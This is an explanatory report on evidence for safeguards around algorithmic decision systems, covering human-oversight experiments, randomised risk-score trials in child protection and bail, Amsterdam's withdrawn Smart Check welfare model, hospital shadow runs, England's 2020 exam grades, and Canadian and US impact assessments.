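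In an experiment at the University of Washington, participants followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed choices by 528 people in the United States, recruited online, who screened CVs for 16 occupations. Each time, participants had four minutes to read about five candidates and pick three to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers dropped any response that included the fifth candidate, so every remaining choice favoured one race by two to one.

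There was no real AI behind the recommendations. The researchers set the level of bias themselves, and based the moderate level on preferences they had measured in three language models. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None shown | 49% |
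| 50% (neutral) | 49% |
| 74% (moderate bias) | 75% |
| 26% (moderate bias, reversed) | 25% |
| 100% (severe bias) | 90% |
| 0% (severe bias, reversed) | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. However, each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them severely biased, which is too few for a pattern to become obvious.

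Wilson and colleagues matched the four qualified candidates, so participants who took the tool's advice saved time without losing quality. The 90% figure therefore also doesn't show that people will pass over a better candidate because a tool tells them to. In the European experiment, the applicants differed and participants' pay depended on their choice, which may explain much of the gap between the two results. A biased tool probably has the most influence when candidates are nearly equal, which is true of many candidates close to an employer's cut-off.

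### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

By then Green had used his findings on human judgement to criticise the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies also cause harm. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the vendor and the agency's managers.

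Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would then review the agency's case. The European and Washington experiments support his first point, since merely giving a reviewer the power to say no did little to remove a tool's bias. They did not test his second point, about blame, which depends on how courts and managers treat the official afterwards.

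The EU's AI Act makes the reviewer's job harder still. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the people who oversee high-risk systems under the Act must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. In hiring, the developer and the employer may disagree about what a fair result is, so there is no agreed answer to judge the reviewer against. For now, anyone who wants to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to a machine has little to rely on except expert testimony.

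The best reply to Green is that most experiments give reviewers only a few minutes, no training and no information that the tool lacks. Better conditions might produce better oversight, but the evidence on which conditions help is mixed. Some participants in the Washington experiment first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that employers use in bias training. They chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them in some conditions.

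Experience in hiring made no detectable difference in the Washington experiment. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studied child-abuse hotline staff who had been shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. It found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the errors. This was not an experiment, so workers who received wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure.

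### Risk scores in live use

The strongest evidence that people can use a risk score well comes from a large county in Colorado, where child-protection teams choose about 30% of reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised which families' scores the teams could see, in a trial that covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. The score ran from 1 to 20 and came from a fairly simple regression model that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race or the new allegation.

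The teams knew the allegation and had been trained on how the score could mislead. For example, a child with no history tends to get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. Teams of about five people discussed each family and had to decide unanimously. They could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

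Children whose scores the teams could see went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment. An index of six such measures was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and injury admissions were 21% lower (p = 0.068). The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. The first result only just meets the usual 5% standard, and the second misses it. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combined them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results.

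Grimon and Mills found that the teams achieved this without just following the score. They investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring families, than teams without the score. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history summarised in a score, they spent more of the discussion on recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison relies on statistical modelling because the law did not allow a test group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

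The effect on racial gaps is less certain. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, and with it they investigated both at similar rates. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The estimates also suggest that gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80%, though none of these changes is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in their statistical code.

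Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and later maltreatment reports fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. The improvement came about differently from Colorado's, where high scores did not lead to more investigations. The drop in reports is also harder to interpret, because children who have left home are less likely to be reported again for maltreatment there.

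A score for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, changed much less. The Public Safety Assessment adds up weighted points for a person's criminal history and age, and involves no machine learning. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report a trial in which court staff calculated the score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge demanded cash from these people:

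| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 = 21% | 33 of 204 = 16% |
| Men | 197 of 747 = 26% | 210 of 744 = 28% |
| Non-white | 122 of 447 = 27% | 116 of 441 = 26% |
| White | 116 of 496 = 23% | 127 of 507 = 25% |
| Everyone | 238 of 943 = 25% | 243 of 948 = 26% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5 points to 12, and the gap between non-white and white people shrank from 4 to 1. Both changes have standard errors of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain them. Using a more elaborate method, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. They found little effect on racial differences. Their data were preliminary, and a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

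It is harder to tell whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, because nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation offers a way round this. Suppose the judge makes an error by accepting a signature bond from someone who then commits a new crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would not have committed one. The number of people in the second group equals everyone who would not offend, minus those of them who received signature bonds. Nobody knows how many people would not offend, but random assignment makes their share about the same with the score and without it, so it cancels out:

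change in error rate = change in share released on signature who offend − change in share released on signature who do not

In the first-year data, the share of people who received a signature bond and offended was 22.4% without the score and 21.3% with it. The share who received one and did not offend was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the score, but the standard error is 3.7 points, so the data are consistent with no change.

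*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* developed the general method, applied it to a slightly updated version of the data, and also found no improvement in the judge's accuracy. Seeing the score made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often. But replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions worse, mainly because more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail. The judge therefore often corrected the score's mistakes by overruling it, which is the purpose of human oversight.

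The Dane County judge had full authority to overrule the score and knew things it left out, such as the police account of the arrest. The Colorado teams had the same authority and extra information of their own, so these can't fully explain the better decisions there. The teams also had to discuss each case with colleagues, and Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams. But they randomised only the score, so their trial cannot show how much the discussion or the training contributed.

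Dane County's results are also hard to generalise because, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes, the analysis covers only one judge. Another judge might have ignored the score or always followed it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, to evaluate the score and look for ways to improve it. Its statistical method draws on the text of police affidavits because judges read them but the score does not use them.

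### Who chooses the auditor

The best evidence on whether auditors become more honest when their clients stop paying them comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

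In a two-year trial, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors from a central pool, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. More honest reporting led the plants to cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, probably because the state regulator received the reports and could act on them.

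The trial shows that the whole arrangement worked, but not which part mattered most, so a government that copied only the random assignment might get much less benefit. Duflo and colleagues also ran the trial in a system where false reporting was widespread. A reform has less to correct where auditors are already fairly honest.

The result applies best to AI audits in which the auditor calculates a fixed statistic from complete records, such as the impact ratios required in New York. A second auditor can repeat that calculation as easily as a second technician can repeat an emissions reading. Researchers could also look for the same pattern of false reports. If auditors skewed their results to please clients, they would report unusually many impact ratios just above 0.8 and few just below.

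Other AI audits are harder to check. The developer may have changed the model since the first audit, or the second auditor may have good reasons to prefer a different fairness measure. Two competent, honest auditors could then disagree, which is much less likely with a reading from a chimney.

### Testing several safeguards together

None of these trials compared a full set of safeguards with none. The Colorado trial came closest to ordinary use, but the same trained teams reviewed both groups of families, meeting in the same way and with the same power to decide. It therefore measured what a score added under those conditions. An agency that bought the score but skipped the training might get a different result. None of the trials randomised impact assessments, staged rollouts or the right to appeal.

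The experiments measured only part of what fairness involves. Hospital records cannot show whether an investigation frightened a family that had done nothing wrong. Families that the Colorado teams chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them, so they could not have contested the report or the score. The laboratory experiments were narrower still. No applicant lost a job, and the experiments ended after a few choices, so they cannot show whether reviewers grow more careful with practice or stop reading the files.

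Testing a whole framework would take a different kind of trial. Staff can see a score in one case and not in the next, but an impact assessment or an appeals office covers everyone the organisation deals with. Researchers would therefore have to randomise organisations. Suppose that the gap between men's and women's selection rates varies among employers with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the safeguards would cut the average gap by 5 points. With the usual 80% power and 5% standard, the number of employers needed in each group is

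2 × 2.80² × 8² / 5² ≈ 40

The trial would need 80 employers, even if each has thousands of applicants, and half of them would have to go without the safeguards during the trial. A law that imposes the safeguards on every employer at once leaves no such comparison group. A legislature that wanted to test whether its law worked could phase the duty in, choose at random which employers must comply first, and compare them with the rest until everyone is covered.

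## Staged rollouts that were observed

Nobody has randomised staged rollout itself, so the evidence comes from organisations that introduced a system in steps and recorded each step. The fullest record is of Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for picking welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, put it into live use in 2023 and withdrew it the same year. European privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' data, so reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

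### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker in Amsterdam normally reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home. The city wanted Smart Check to take over that first reading, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a real problem. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year. They also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

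The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine learning that adds up separate contributions from the features so staff can see what raised a score. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcode that might stand in for them. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit.

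The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
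|---|---|---|
| All flags, right or wrong | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three measures. The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not need investigating, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. So about half the people in these figures needed investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients, which suggests that the figures probably don't describe an ordinary run of applications.

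The city's measure also understated the gap for applicants whose applications were in order. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but among people whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. Equalising the shares would not have closed this gap. If both shares had been 15%, the risk of being flagged despite having an application in order would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

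### The test without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, but their findings did not affect the applicants. The test was therefore as safe as a shadow run, although it used past applications.

The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

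To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counts. In an invented example, investigators found problems in 60 of 100 files from non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 from Western applicants. The standard method counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 cases, so each group's problem files count as 50. It adjusts the files without problems in the opposite direction. The model is then less likely to treat features that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

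After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could continue because the model was now fair.

The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, persisted. The gap in false discovery rates widened, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not looked for. Reweighting was unlikely to avoid a trade-off between fairness measures, since it gives a model no new information about who needs investigating. However, Lighthouse Reports overstates the proof when it calls the trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

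Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the model by nationality could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to those in particular neighbourhoods. He added that such biases would be hard to detect, and the large samples needed to test small subgroups support his point.

### The live pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and investigators could now act on its flags. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register entry.

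In most of the comparisons, the reweighted model was biased in the opposite direction from the original. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main task, since investigations increased and were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

The makeup of the training data explains the excess of flags. More than half the cases in it had warranted investigation, compared with perhaps 7% of ordinary applications, judging by how many people caseworkers flagged. If the two sets of cases differed in no other way, an ordinary applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

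The reversal is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed. The city admitted that what counted as worth investigating was open to interpretation, so staff may also have judged the flagged files differently. That could have changed the measured bias even if the model treated everyone as before. The published accounts include no second consequence-free test on new applications between the reweighting and the pilot, so the team seems to have relied on a correction it had checked only against the data in which it first found the problem.

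Because the model replaced the caseworkers' first reading of every application in the pilot, nobody knows whom the caseworkers would have flagged that summer. The Pulitzer Center account mentions a human reviewing the same applications, but according to the register entry, staff checked each application after the model had labelled it. A reviewer who already knows the label can't show what caseworkers would have decided without the model. The pilot showed that the model wrongly flagged more women than men, but not whether caseworkers, who had done the same in the earlier data, would have done so again.

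The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, much as the Colorado child-protection trial randomised who saw a score. It could also have had caseworkers read every file without seeing the label, and investigated anything they or the model flagged. The second design would have used the applications more efficiently, but more people would have been investigated.

Accounts of the pilot differ even on how well the model performed overall. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the model's performance had deteriorated. Lighthouse worked from totals that the city supplied, and when the city reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results. There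 is no good way to settle the disagreement without a comparison group from the same months.

### Whether chance could explain the reversal

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model during the pilot. Whether chance could produce a 22% difference among that many depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged, which the articles do not give. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that half the applicants were women:

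| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 800 = 5% | 49 of 800 = 6.1% | 1.0 |
| 80 of 800 = 10% | 98 of 800 = 12.2% | 1.4 |
| 160 of 800 = 20% | 195 of 800 = 24.4% | 2.1 |

The gap reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18% of the men. If the overall rate was between 14% and 18%, as in the original model's figures, the gap falls a little short. Lighthouse also compared eight pairs of groups. If the comparisons were independent, a perfectly fair model would have about a one in three chance of failing at least one at the 5% significance level. Several overlap, which lowers that chance somewhat.

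The reversal appeared for nationality as well as gender, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, though both results come from the same applicants. The pilot's figures give some reason to suspect that the model was biased against women, but they fall well short of proof. In its evaluation, the city also called the bias analysis inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

De Koning and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, which was a sensible estimate. If the true rates were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, a test with the usual 80% power would need about 6,400 applications. The pilot handled 1,600 in three months, so it would have needed a year, and it would have wrongly flagged about 700 people in that time. Repeating the consequence-free test on new applications would have spared those people, but staff would have had to re-examine thousands of files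 with no direct benefit to the city.

### What welfare recipients and officials said

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the public had too little control over how the city used algorithms.

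The city removed age and some other variables and went ahead, with approval from its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte. De Koning told reporters that the council would never have accepted the idea, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But the council's point about proportionality would apply even to a model with no bias, so removing variables did not address it.

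Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was originally due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide. By then the team had been working on Smart Check for years.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and it could not be certain that the model met this requirement. He later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

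### Failure or success

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the system failed even though the city had followed all the advice about responsible AI. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says more cautiously that the city failed to develop an algorithm that was "fair beyond doubt". The city had carried out impact assessments, sought expert advice, used an explainable model and corrected for bias, but was still unwilling to keep the model.

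The same events can also be read as a success. The consequence-free test revealed a large bias before it could hurt anyone, and the pilot revealed new problems within a few months, when fewer than 1,600 people had been exposed to them. By contrast, Rotterdam's model had put thousands of welfare recipients under investigation since 2018, and hundreds had lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

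The second reading is more convincing as a judgement on staged rollout, which is meant to find a model's faults while few people are exposed and can't make a bad model good. But the decision to stop depended heavily on circumstances. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government two years earlier, so Amsterdam's politicians had strong reasons to avoid any suspicion of discrimination. They had also set a condition that demanded certainty, which no pilot of this size could have met. A city under less pressure might have continued after the same inconclusive results.

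It is also unclear whether stopping the pilot made welfare checks fairer. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that going back was also a decision with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by 2025. Still, the pilot had given the city little reason to switch to the model, since it was no better than caseworkers at finding problems.

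Some critics reject both readings because they object to the model's purpose. De Zwart said the city had used all the tools of responsible AI to continue with a fundamentally bad idea, and suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, reported that Amnesty had similarly called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for agencies to stop using them without waiting for the ban. A rollout can't resolve this disagreement, because it tests how well the model profiles people, and the critics object to the profiling itself.

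### Shadow runs in hospitals

The results of shadow runs are easier to check in hospitals than in welfare offices. A patient's later scans or surgery usually show whether the model was right, even if no doctor saw its output. In a welfare office, nobody learns whether an unflagged application had a problem unless somebody investigates it.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a shadow run of a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The developers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. The AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients in the shadow run, which is no better than a coin toss.

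The team traced the problem to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After corrections, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in shadow runs on two further sets of patients. Amsterdam seems to have skipped this step of testing the corrected model again before anyone relied on it. The team also found that patients did not understand how the model would be used in their care, and designed the model's interface with this in mind.

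A model can have a good overall AUC and still perform poorly in a small group, so fairness needs a separate check. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats testing for bias across patient groups as a core requirement of the shadow stage, before a model influences care. Hospitals may struggle to meet this requirement. If a shadow run covers 1,000 patients, of whom 5% have the disease and 10% belong to a minority group, it will include only about five minority patients with the disease. If the model misses two of them, nobody can tell whether the cause was bias or chance.

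Some teams check for bias earlier, in an offline test. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* evaluated a model meant to prompt doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their care. The team compared the model's performance across racial groups before using it, and planned a live dashboard to track disparities after launch. Incomplete data on race and recent deaths weaken the offline comparison. The dashboard could reveal some things that the offline test could not, such as whether patients of different races used health care differently after the model flagged them.

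*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow run in Britain's National Health Service, in which the team hid an AI system's output from radiologists and compared it with their findings. The team used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. Because the radiologists did not see the output, the team could not observe how they would react to it, including whether they would defer to it more for some patients than for others.

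*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that hospitals use different terms and methods for these trials and have no formal guidance. A statement that a model "passed" a shadow run therefore means little unless the hospital also says what it measured, for which groups and on how many patients.

### England's exam grades

When the pandemic cancelled England's exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, set grades with a statistical formula that involved no machine learning. Ofqual went straight from testing the formula offline to full use. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject. For large classes, the formula ignored the predictions. It took the school's recent grades in that subject, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned them in order of rank. A brilliant student at a school where nobody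 had recently earned a top grade had little chance of getting one.

Ofqual kept the teachers' predictions for classes of five or fewer, because past results were too sparse to use. Those predictions were generous on average, and private schools had more of the small classes. When Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August, the share of grades at A or above had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 at comprehensives. About 39% of all A-level grades were lower than the teachers' predictions.

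Ofqual had tested the formula on data from 2019, but teachers had not ranked their students that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This made the formula look more accurate than it could be with teachers' rankings. A shadow run could not have corrected this, since there were no exams in 2020 to compare the grades with. Ofqual could have shown schools their provisional grades before results day and asked them to report implausible ones. It also had something close to a pilot in Scotland, which published grades from a similar process on 4 August. Pupils in poorer areas had lost the most from the adjustments there, and the Scottish government withdrew those grades a week later, two days before England published its own.

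The British government dropped the formula on 17 August and let students keep the higher of the two grades, but some had already lost their university places. The speed of the reversal fits Gans's argument that harm shows up sooner when use is wider, since hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Few systems are that visible. A welfare applicant in Rotterdam, for example, could not see how the model had scored anyone else.

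### How often pilots end in withdrawal

Nobody appears to have counted how often pilots of decision systems end in withdrawal. Even in medicine, where researchers publish more about their trials than most deployers do, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations retire their models.

Public registers could be used to count withdrawals, but they would need better entries. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. The entry was last edited in September 2025, but it still presents the favourable bias analysis from before the pilot and states that the city will decide after the pilot whether the new method is better. It gives no reason for the model's retirement.

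The published cases are also unrepresentative. Reporters could follow Smart Check closely because Amsterdam believed it had built a fair system and gave them the documents as soon as they asked. In their other investigations, they had spent more than a year fighting for similar material.

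## Impact assessments on paper and in practice

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its live pilot, not its written assessments. Canada and the United States nonetheless require written assessments for government use of certain systems, and both publish enough to show how officials carry them out.

### How Canada scores a system

A Canadian federal department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide updated in May 2026. Officials state, for example, whether the decision is reversible, whether the algorithm can explain its outputs and whom they have consulted. They complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before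 launch, to check that the answers fit the system they built. They must publish the second version and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

Answers to the risk questions add points. The last column gives invented scores for a system that helps officials decide benefit claims:

| Section | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
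| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The invented system scores 90 of 169 points, or 53%. Scores up to 25% are Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and above that Level IV, so this system is at Level III, "high impact". The department can also earn up to 77 points for precautions such as audit trails and an appeals process. If it earns at least 62 of them (80%), it deducts 15% from the risk score. That would lower the invented system's score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and move it to Level II. With 61 points for precautions, the system would get no deduction and stay at Level III.

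The level determines some of the department's duties, including the type of review and how much humans must be involved in decisions. Systems at Level II or above must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

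This scoring can understate the danger to the people affected. The questions about impact carry 52 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the maximum scores for impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would get 60 points, or 36%, and be rated Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but low scores on technical questions can offset severe effects on people. The guide also tells officials who don't know an answer to select the lowest-scoring option. A department that has never checked whether its system disadvantages disabled people can therefore get a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it does.

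### A visa system at Level II

Canada's immigration department published an assessment of the system it uses to triage applications for temporary resident visas. The system was rated Level II, roughly 44 to 84 points on the current scale. Yet *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) reports that the department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department reasoned that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable decisions and complies with the law. Officers who handle the remaining applications don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis, so that neither can sway them.

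A system that automates only favourable decisions can still cause harm. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for visas from each of two countries, and the system approves 60 from the first and 20 from the second. Officers then refuse a tenth of the remaining applicants from each country, without knowing how the system sorted them. Four people from the first country and eight from the second are refused, although officers made every refusal. The assessment can't show whether anything like this happens in Canada, because that would require approval and refusal rates for each group.

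### How many assessments Canada has published

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* says an early Globe and Mail report found only one completed assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board, the body responsible for the rule. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the duty took effect.

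Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. Comparing the two figures would exaggerate any shortfall, because they are more than a year apart, 44% of the listed systems were still in development, and the duty covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Some internal tools still affect the public, such as one that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. These figures cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, partly because the register leaves out most of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies, and about a quarter of its entries do not specify what data the system uses.

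It is even harder to tell whether an assessment has ever changed or stopped a Canadian project, and none of these sources identifies a case. The best evidence would come from comparing the design-phase version of an assessment with the version from just before launch, since any risk that officials removed in between should lower the score. But departments only have to publish the second version, so a project abandoned after the first might leave no public assessment.

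### The American deadline

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, set its current rules in memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It directs agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and offer appeals. According to the National Law Review's summary, they must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, performance and continuing effects.

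Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. They can obtain a waiver if a requirement would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", but they must report the waiver publicly. Small, short pilots are exempt, although agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

The public can follow this through inventories, in which each agency lists its AI uses and answers questions about them. The combined 2025 inventory, which leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

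That figure comes from inventories that agencies had published before the deadline, and much of the gap came from one department. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found that 102 deployed high-impact entries had no answer about potential impacts, and that 94 of these belonged to Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that, around the deadline, the department filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. That makes 94 uses, so they are probably the same entries. The inventory doesn't show whether the department had done the work earlier without publishing it or did it in a hurry that spring.

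The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as in progress and the independent review as not completed. Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and several other departments had posted no update. Waivers were rare, but the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

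### Moving a system out of the category

Agencies rarely needed waivers because they decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and a use outside that category needs no impact assessment. Das and colleagues matched entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see how agencies used this power. Of the 272 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 228 became high-impact in 2025. Agencies relabelled another 16 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They relabelled the remaining 28 as "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

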